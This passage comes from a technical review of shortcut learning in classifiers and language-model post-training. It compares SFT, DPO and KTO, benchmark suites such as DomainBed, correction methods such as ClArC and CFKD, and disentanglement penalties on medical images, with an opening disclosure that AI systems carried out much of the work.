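Researchers designed the feature-strength experiments and wrote up the results, but an AI research system and a coding assistant carried out most of the work. The researchers checked the designs and baselines and confirmed that the code reproduced the main numbers, but they did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

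The researchers' biggest concern is how they generated the data. Language models wrote and checked most of the passages, and the researchers read only a sample, so a consistent flaw could make a feature look weaker or stronger than it is. For example, if the passages meant to contain lies also differed in some unnoticed way, the test would not compare only the two named features. Agreement between different language models does little to rule this out, because they read passages produced in the same way.

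### Supervised finetuning, DPO and KTO

The training method might also affect which feature a model learns. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single answers marked as good or bad.

DPO is not protected against shortcuts by design. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, it minimises

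$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. As *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out, any feature that differs between the two answers can increase the difference in $r$. If preferred answers contain a date and rejected ones do not, the model can lower its loss by favouring dates. In an earlier version of the feature-strength study with 21 features, DPO and SFT led to the same winner whenever one feature was clearly stronger.

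Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared all three methods on nine datasets with planted shortcuts. In each dataset, the shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They trained 162 Llama models, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, and tested them on a wider range of examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of training examples affected.

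| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers contain certain words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Documents: right answers contain certain words | 46.6%, 46.9% | 30.5%, 30.7% | 31.1%, 30.6% |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
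| Documents: answers come late in the text | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Documents: the right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5%, 32.9% | 40.1%, 37.1% | 38.4%, 39.9% |

Nearly all the models scored close to zero on the other two datasets, which also tested instructions, so those results say little about shortcuts.

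Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are better for maths and SFT is better for questions about documents. But these differences already appeared when the shortcut affected only 10% of examples, and in most rows they changed little at 90%. They may reflect how well each method teaches the task more than how well it resists a shortcut. In the last two document tests, where the shortcut clearly reduced accuracy, SFT lost the most and DPO the least.

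The training settings could explain part of that result. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate almost seven times that of DPO, which made one pass. DPO may have resisted the planted patterns because it changed the models less. Scores for the models before this training would have helped to test that explanation, but the study doesn't report them.

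## Comparisons that run several methods on the same data

Most of the results so far come from each method's own developers, who also chose the data, the competing methods and the tuning rules. Even the baselines differ, as the scores for standard training on Waterbirds showed. A few studies avoid this problem by running many methods under one set of rules.

### The earlier suites

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite for testing domain generalisation, in which a classifier trains on data from several sources, such as photographs and sketches, and is tested on a source it has not seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, and carefully implemented standard training matched the best results on all seven. Earlier papers had reported gains over standard training, which *Are We Making Progress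 in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes largely to inconsistent evaluation.

One source of inconsistency was model selection, which means choosing the settings and when to stop training. Researchers usually pick the model with the highest validation accuracy, but this is a doubtful guide if the target data look different from the validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ran their experiments with three selection rules and argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

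Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, studied groups that are rare in the training data by training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. The algorithms helped with some kinds of shift but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy made some other measures worse. Most of the algorithms rely on group labels in the validation data for model selection. They found that choosing models by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs only the task labels, worked surprisingly well.

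That rule can still select the wrong classifier. On the 1,000 bird photographs from the first section, the background classifier correctly labels about 95% of each class and the bird classifier about 90%, so the rule selects the background classifier. It probably works better on data like CelebA, where the rare group (blond men) belongs to the smaller class.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how methods rank on different datasets. In Yang and colleagues' results, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

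Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark. Standard training must do much worse in some groups than in others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty must rank the methods similarly. By difficulty they mean how much the shortcut gets in the way of the task. To measure it, they train one network the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst group:

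$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{standard network})}$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Shortcuts therefore don't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++, which could explain why the methods rank so differently on it.

MultiNLI met the first two conditions but failed the third. This conclusion is less certain than the others because $K$ depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and they acknowledge that $K$ values from the two networks cannot be compared.

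Of the 22 methods the study compared, Group DRO and three simple forms of rebalancing most consistently had high worst-group accuracy. The study also suggests choosing a method for a new dataset by finding the benchmark with the closest $K$ and using the method that did best there. In a test on eight datasets, this was never more than 2.3 points better than always using Group DRO, and on one dataset it was 3.6 points worse.

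### Scarce data and a biased validation set

Many of these comparisons use validation data with plenty of examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, asked what happens when the data are scarce and the validation set has the same bias as the training set. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut |
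|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or healthy tissue | hospital, visible as a colour cast |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

For each of the first four datasets, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one shortcut value and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two shortcut values and the other is split 98% to 2%. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles was too small to resample, so they used all 1,507 images with their natural correlation.

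They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset in the standard way, without pretraining, and applied every correction method to that same network. The main measure was the average of the accuracies in the four groups. For most methods, they also chose the settings using this average on the validation set.

### The methods that Delzer and Bender tested

Group DRO and DFR served as established baselines. The other three methods come from research on explaining a network's decisions.

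Two belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both start by finding the direction $v$ in the representation that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, using images of one class only. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then gives every image the same value along that direction. For a vector $a$, a direction $v$ of length one, and the average vector $z$ of the images without the shortcut, the new vector is

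$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v$$

With the two-number encoder from the first section, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land differ only in the second number, so $v=(0,1)$. If land counts as "without the shortcut", every photograph gets a background value of −1 and keeps its bird value. Computing $v$ from a single class keeps bird information out of it, as in TC-LEACE. The later layers then train further on the new vectors.

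Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) adds a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the vectors. The penalty is the square of the rate at which the network's output changes as a vector moves along $v$, so it is zero if the output does not respond to the shortcut.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images:

1. An image generator changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer.
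2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the changed image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the change probably affected only the shortcut. The method adds the image to the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

For a landbird in a forest, the generator might replace the trees with a lake. If the classifier then predicts "waterbird", the teacher corrects the label, and the image joins the training data as a landbird on water. CFKD can therefore fill groups that have no training examples. Delzer and Bender cite a 2023 experiment in which CFKD reduced reliance on a shortcut that was completely correlated with the label.

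### Results with correct group labels

The table shows average test accuracy across the four groups. Group DRO, DFR and both ClArC methods had access to the true shortcut labels.

| Dataset | Standard training | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
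| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
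| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine and second on two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because only a specialist can tell whether an altered tissue image is realistic. Group DRO and P-ClArC were the only methods that improved the average on all nine, sometimes by less than a point.

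The experiment gave CFKD an advantage by replacing its human expert with a network trained on group-balanced data, a kind of data the other methods did not have. The generator made four altered images from each original, so a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 for each dataset of 1,000. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of that method.

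The conditions also put the two baselines at a disadvantage. DFR works best on images that the encoder has not seen, but there were none to spare, so it used eight training images from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR gained 10.2 points there and came within 1.2 points of CFKD. The lack of pretraining probably hurt DFR too, as it had in Kirichenko and colleagues' own tests on Waterbirds.

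Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to correct one that had already memorised most of the rare examples. The results show how well the methods correct an existing classifier with very little data, and they do not contradict the much better results of both baselines on larger datasets.

### Group labels from SpRAy

In practice, the shortcut may not be labelled, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This method computes how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to the prediction for each image, then clusters images with similar patterns of contributions. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a shortcut. In principle, one cluster might contain the faces that the network classified by the mouth and another the faces it classified by the watermark.

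SpRAy gave accurate labels only for Squares, and no usable ones for asymmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 or either version of CelebA Blond. On symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images it put in one of the rare groups belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, which stood out more than the colour cast, and the CelebA Blond images tended to cluster by background colour.

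Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

In the next table, the first number is the average group accuracy with true labels and the second is the result with SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
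|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1%, 52.1% | 61.3%, 64.2% | 78.6%, 76.1% | 79.6%, 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9%, 68.8% | 77.1%, 76.8% | 85.2%, 76.2% | 92.4%, 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5%, 54.0% | 56.3%, 59.6% | 65.9%, 64.6% | 68.7%, 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8%, 77.5% | 81.0%, 77.0% | 81.5%, 76.5% | 75.1%, 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7%, 76.1% | 79.2%, 73.5% | 76.6%, 78.3% | 79.8%, 68.8% |

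Accuracy usually fell, as expected with worse labels. But on Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, P-ClArC lost 9.0 points on the asymmetric version and RR-ClArC gained 7.2 on the symmetric one. Something other than label quality must have caused these changes, and many of the differences between methods in the first table are no larger.

### Why tuning became unreliable

Delzer and Bender trace the swings mainly to model selection. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the four-group average by 12.5 points. A poor classifier that correctly labels 30% of the rare group would have a 9% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search over 100 such classifiers would find about nine with a perfect validation score in that group, if their errors were independent.

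Choosing settings on a validation set is least reliable for methods with many settings, because trying more of them gives more chances for a lucky result. P-ClArC, for example, requires choosing which layer to apply the projection to. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, layer 1 was best on the validation set, but layer 6 was best on the test set. On Follicles, the chosen setting scored 76.6%, while another way of computing the shortcut's direction would have scored 81.1%.

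RR-ClArC was even more sensitive. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the setting ranked twelfth on the validation set would have done about as well on the test set as the best setting with true labels. The method could therefore still correct the network despite the wrong labels, but the validation ranking did not identify the setting that did so. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random.

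Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, which probably made Group DRO's results more consistent. CFKD avoided group labels in tuning as well. Training stops based on the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. CFKD therefore depends on the teacher instead of the validation set, and the teacher has to judge images from the rare groups correctly.

### Ten methods on medical images

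Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that try to separate the intended feature from the shortcut inside the representation. Their encoder outputs only four numbers. One head predicts the task label from the first two, and another predicts the shortcut from the last two. Most of the methods add a penalty when the two halves depend on each other. The study covers six approaches:

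- standard training with the two heads and no penalty
- rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations during training
- adversarial training with gradient reversal, which uses one undivided representation
- a penalty on distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two halves are independent
- a penalty on mutual information, which an extra network called MINE estimates during training
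- a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much the distributions of the two halves differ

They tested the last four with and without rebalancing, for ten versions in all. Every version except standard training needs the shortcut's value for each training image. Standard training used that value only for its second head.

The first dataset, Morpho-MNIST, contains handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was thin or thick writing. The second, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. The third contains OCT scans, cross-sectional images of the retina. The label was drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitates scanner noise. In the training data, the shortcut and label agreed in 95% of images.

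Each dataset had three test sets. The original came with the dataset, the balanced one had no correlation, and the reversed one had the opposite correlation, so 95% of its images showed combinations that were rare in training. The researchers did five training runs on different parts of the data and kept the model with the lowest validation loss from each run.

The next table gives the AUROC on the reversed test set. The "probe" columns give the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the shortcut from the part of the representation meant for the task. The probe's test data are balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%.

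| Method | Digits | Probe | X-rays | Probe | OCT | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 80% | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 84% | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 59% | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 55% | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 64% | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 52% | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
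| Mutual information | 0.98 | 48% | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 52% | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% |
| MMD | 0.91 | 72% | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.97 | 98% | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

The two best methods were distance correlation with rebalancing and mutual information without it. On the digits, both gained about 10 points over standard training, from 0.88 to 0.98. They gained much more on the medical images: 39 points on the X-rays and 23 or 24 on the OCT scans. Standard training scored 0.46 on the X-rays, which is below chance.

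The methods' scores were closer together on the other test sets. With balanced data, the best method beat standard training by 3 points on the digits, 9 on the X-rays and 7 on the OCT scans. On the original OCT scans, which had no filter, every method scored 0.98 or 0.99.

Rebalancing alone came within a point of the best score on the digits and the X-rays, so the extra penalty added little task accuracy on these two datasets. On the X-rays, the difference was well within the variation between runs. The probe could still predict the writing style from the rebalanced classifier's representation 84% of the time, so the classifier encoded the shortcut without relying on it much. The penalty helped more on the OCT scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the score from 0.90 to 0.98, although the score for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points between runs.

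Adversarial training reduced the leakage, but much of it remained in the medical images, as it did in the encoders that Elazar and Goldberg tested on tweets. On the X-rays, it scored 20 points lower than rebalancing. It was meant to remove information about sex from data where sex and disease agreed 95% of the time, so it probably removed signs of the disease as well. Rebalancing reduces this problem, and adding it to adversarial training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.72.

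Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may have done badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler possible reason is that MMD is zero whenever the two halves have the same distribution, even if they are identical copies. The penalty therefore does not require independence and may even reward an encoder for putting the shortcut in both halves. The probe's 98% on the digits fits this explanation.

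How much the methods helped depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label. On the digits, no method helped noticeably until shortcut and label agreed in more than 85% of training images. At 98% agreement, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and up to 40 or 50 on the OCT scans. On the X-rays, some methods helped at 70% to 85% agreement, but adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%.

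The two best methods also differed in training time. On the digits, the mutual-information method took 501 minutes and distance correlation with rebalancing took 3. The experiments covered one known shortcut at a time, and none tested complete correlation between the shortcut and the label, where rebalancing would have no rare images to repeat.

### Other comparisons with adversarial training

Two more papers from 2026 include adversarial methods among their baselines. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared adversarial removal of colour with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on coloured digits. IRM uses training data from several environments to learn a representation on which the same head works best in all of them. An "oracle" trained on grey images shows the performance possible without the shortcut.

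| Method | Target accuracy, 500 examples | Target accuracy, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial removal | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

Adversarial removal was the best of the three, but its lead over standard training shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5 as the data grew. Quadrupling the data helped standard training far more than either special method did.

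*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used an adversary for a different purpose, to hide whether an image came from the source or the target data. The paper tested this and other ways of adapting to unlabelled target images on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, with very few target images available. Most of the existing methods improved little on standard training, and some did worse. The paper attributes this to making source and target vectors similar overall, which can align backgrounds instead of birds. Its own method beat standard training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but this test was again run by the method's developers.

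### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

DomainBed's main result, that standard training does as well as special methods, may also reflect a fault in the tests. Across many datasets, classifiers with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If a shortcut raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, the two should often move in opposite directions. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue from this pattern that the target data in most such tests lack the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful, so removing shortcuts gives no advantage.

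The bird example shows how this can happen. One classifier uses the bird and is right 90% of the time everywhere. The other uses the background, so its accuracy is one minus the mix rate. The background classifier scores 95% on source data with a mix rate of 5%, and 92% on target data with a mix rate of 8%. The target test therefore still ranks the shortcut classifier higher, even though the correlation has weakened. The bird classifier is more accurate only when the mix rate is above 10%.

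A valid test therefore needs target data in which the correlation is reversed or much weaker. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) derives a similar condition and shows that source and target accuracy do not have a strong positive link in tests where the correlation is reversed. In Müller and Berens's comparison, the ten methods were hard to distinguish by their scores on the original OCT test set, but their scores on the reversed one ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

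The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examines a version of the coloured digits in which colour has the same link to the label in two domains and the opposite link in a third. Classifiers trained on the first two domains fail badly on the third, and they still do when another training domain with the usual link is added. But if the added domain has the opposite link, the worst result is much closer to the typical one, and the test can no longer be used to identify classifiers that depend on colour.

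Salaudeen and Chiou's team checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite of ten real-world datasets, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They also found harmful shortcuts in the CivilComments text data, according to the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The team advises against averaging scores across datasets, because the average can hide the few that expose a shortcut.

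Pooling examples within one dataset can have the same effect. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the target data of widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. A dataset that shows the pattern overall may still contain examples on which a shortcut does harm.

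By these standards, Waterbirds is a reasonable test. Half of its test photographs break the correlation, and Bell and colleagues ranked it among the most valid of the benchmarks they examined. Studies that found large differences between methods mostly used data of this kind.

### Which methods researchers have compared

The table includes comparisons from earlier sections as well as this one.

| Study | Methods | Data | Extra information |
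|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues; Bell and colleagues | Group DRO, DFR, rebalancing and others | images, text, medical data | group labels, at least for validation in most cases |
| Delzer and Bender | Group DRO, DFR, ClArC, CFKD | five small image datasets | shortcut labels; for CFKD, a teacher |
| Müller and Berens | rebalancing, adversarial training, penalties on dependence | digits, X-rays, OCT scans | shortcut labels for training images |
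| *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* | adversarial training, IRM | coloured digits | colour labels or several environments |
| Kumar, Tan and Sharma | INLP, adversarial training | tweets, MultiNLI, synthetic text | attribute labels |
| Holstege, Wouters and colleagues | INLP, RLACE, LEACE, JSE | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI | concept labels |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | DFR, LEACE, product of experts and others | MultiNLI, CivilComments | patterns proposed by a language model |
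| Lee and colleagues | DivDis, Just Train Twice, Group DRO | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI | for DivDis, unlabelled target data and 16 labels |
| Benoit and colleagues | DivDis, D-BAT | images | unlabelled target data |
| Daniels and colleagues | ACE, DivDis, D-BAT | images, MultiNLI, points on a plane | unlabelled target data; for ACE, a lower bound on the mix rate |

Most studies compare methods that need the same kind of information. Few compare methods that use shortcut labels with methods that use unlabelled target data.

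None of these studies compares adversarial removal with training several disagreeing heads on text. The closest result is for images, where DivDis beat adversarial training on Camelyon17, but that adversarial training was meant to remove information about which hospital each image came from rather than a known shortcut.

Researchers have tested both approaches on text, using MultiNLI with negation as the shortcut, but in separate studies with different measures, so the numbers cannot be compared.

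A direct test would have to run both approaches on the same texts. One option is a set of tweets labelled with the author's age but not with sentiment, in which age and sentiment vary independently. The adversary could train on the age labels, and the heads could use the same tweets as unlabelled target data.
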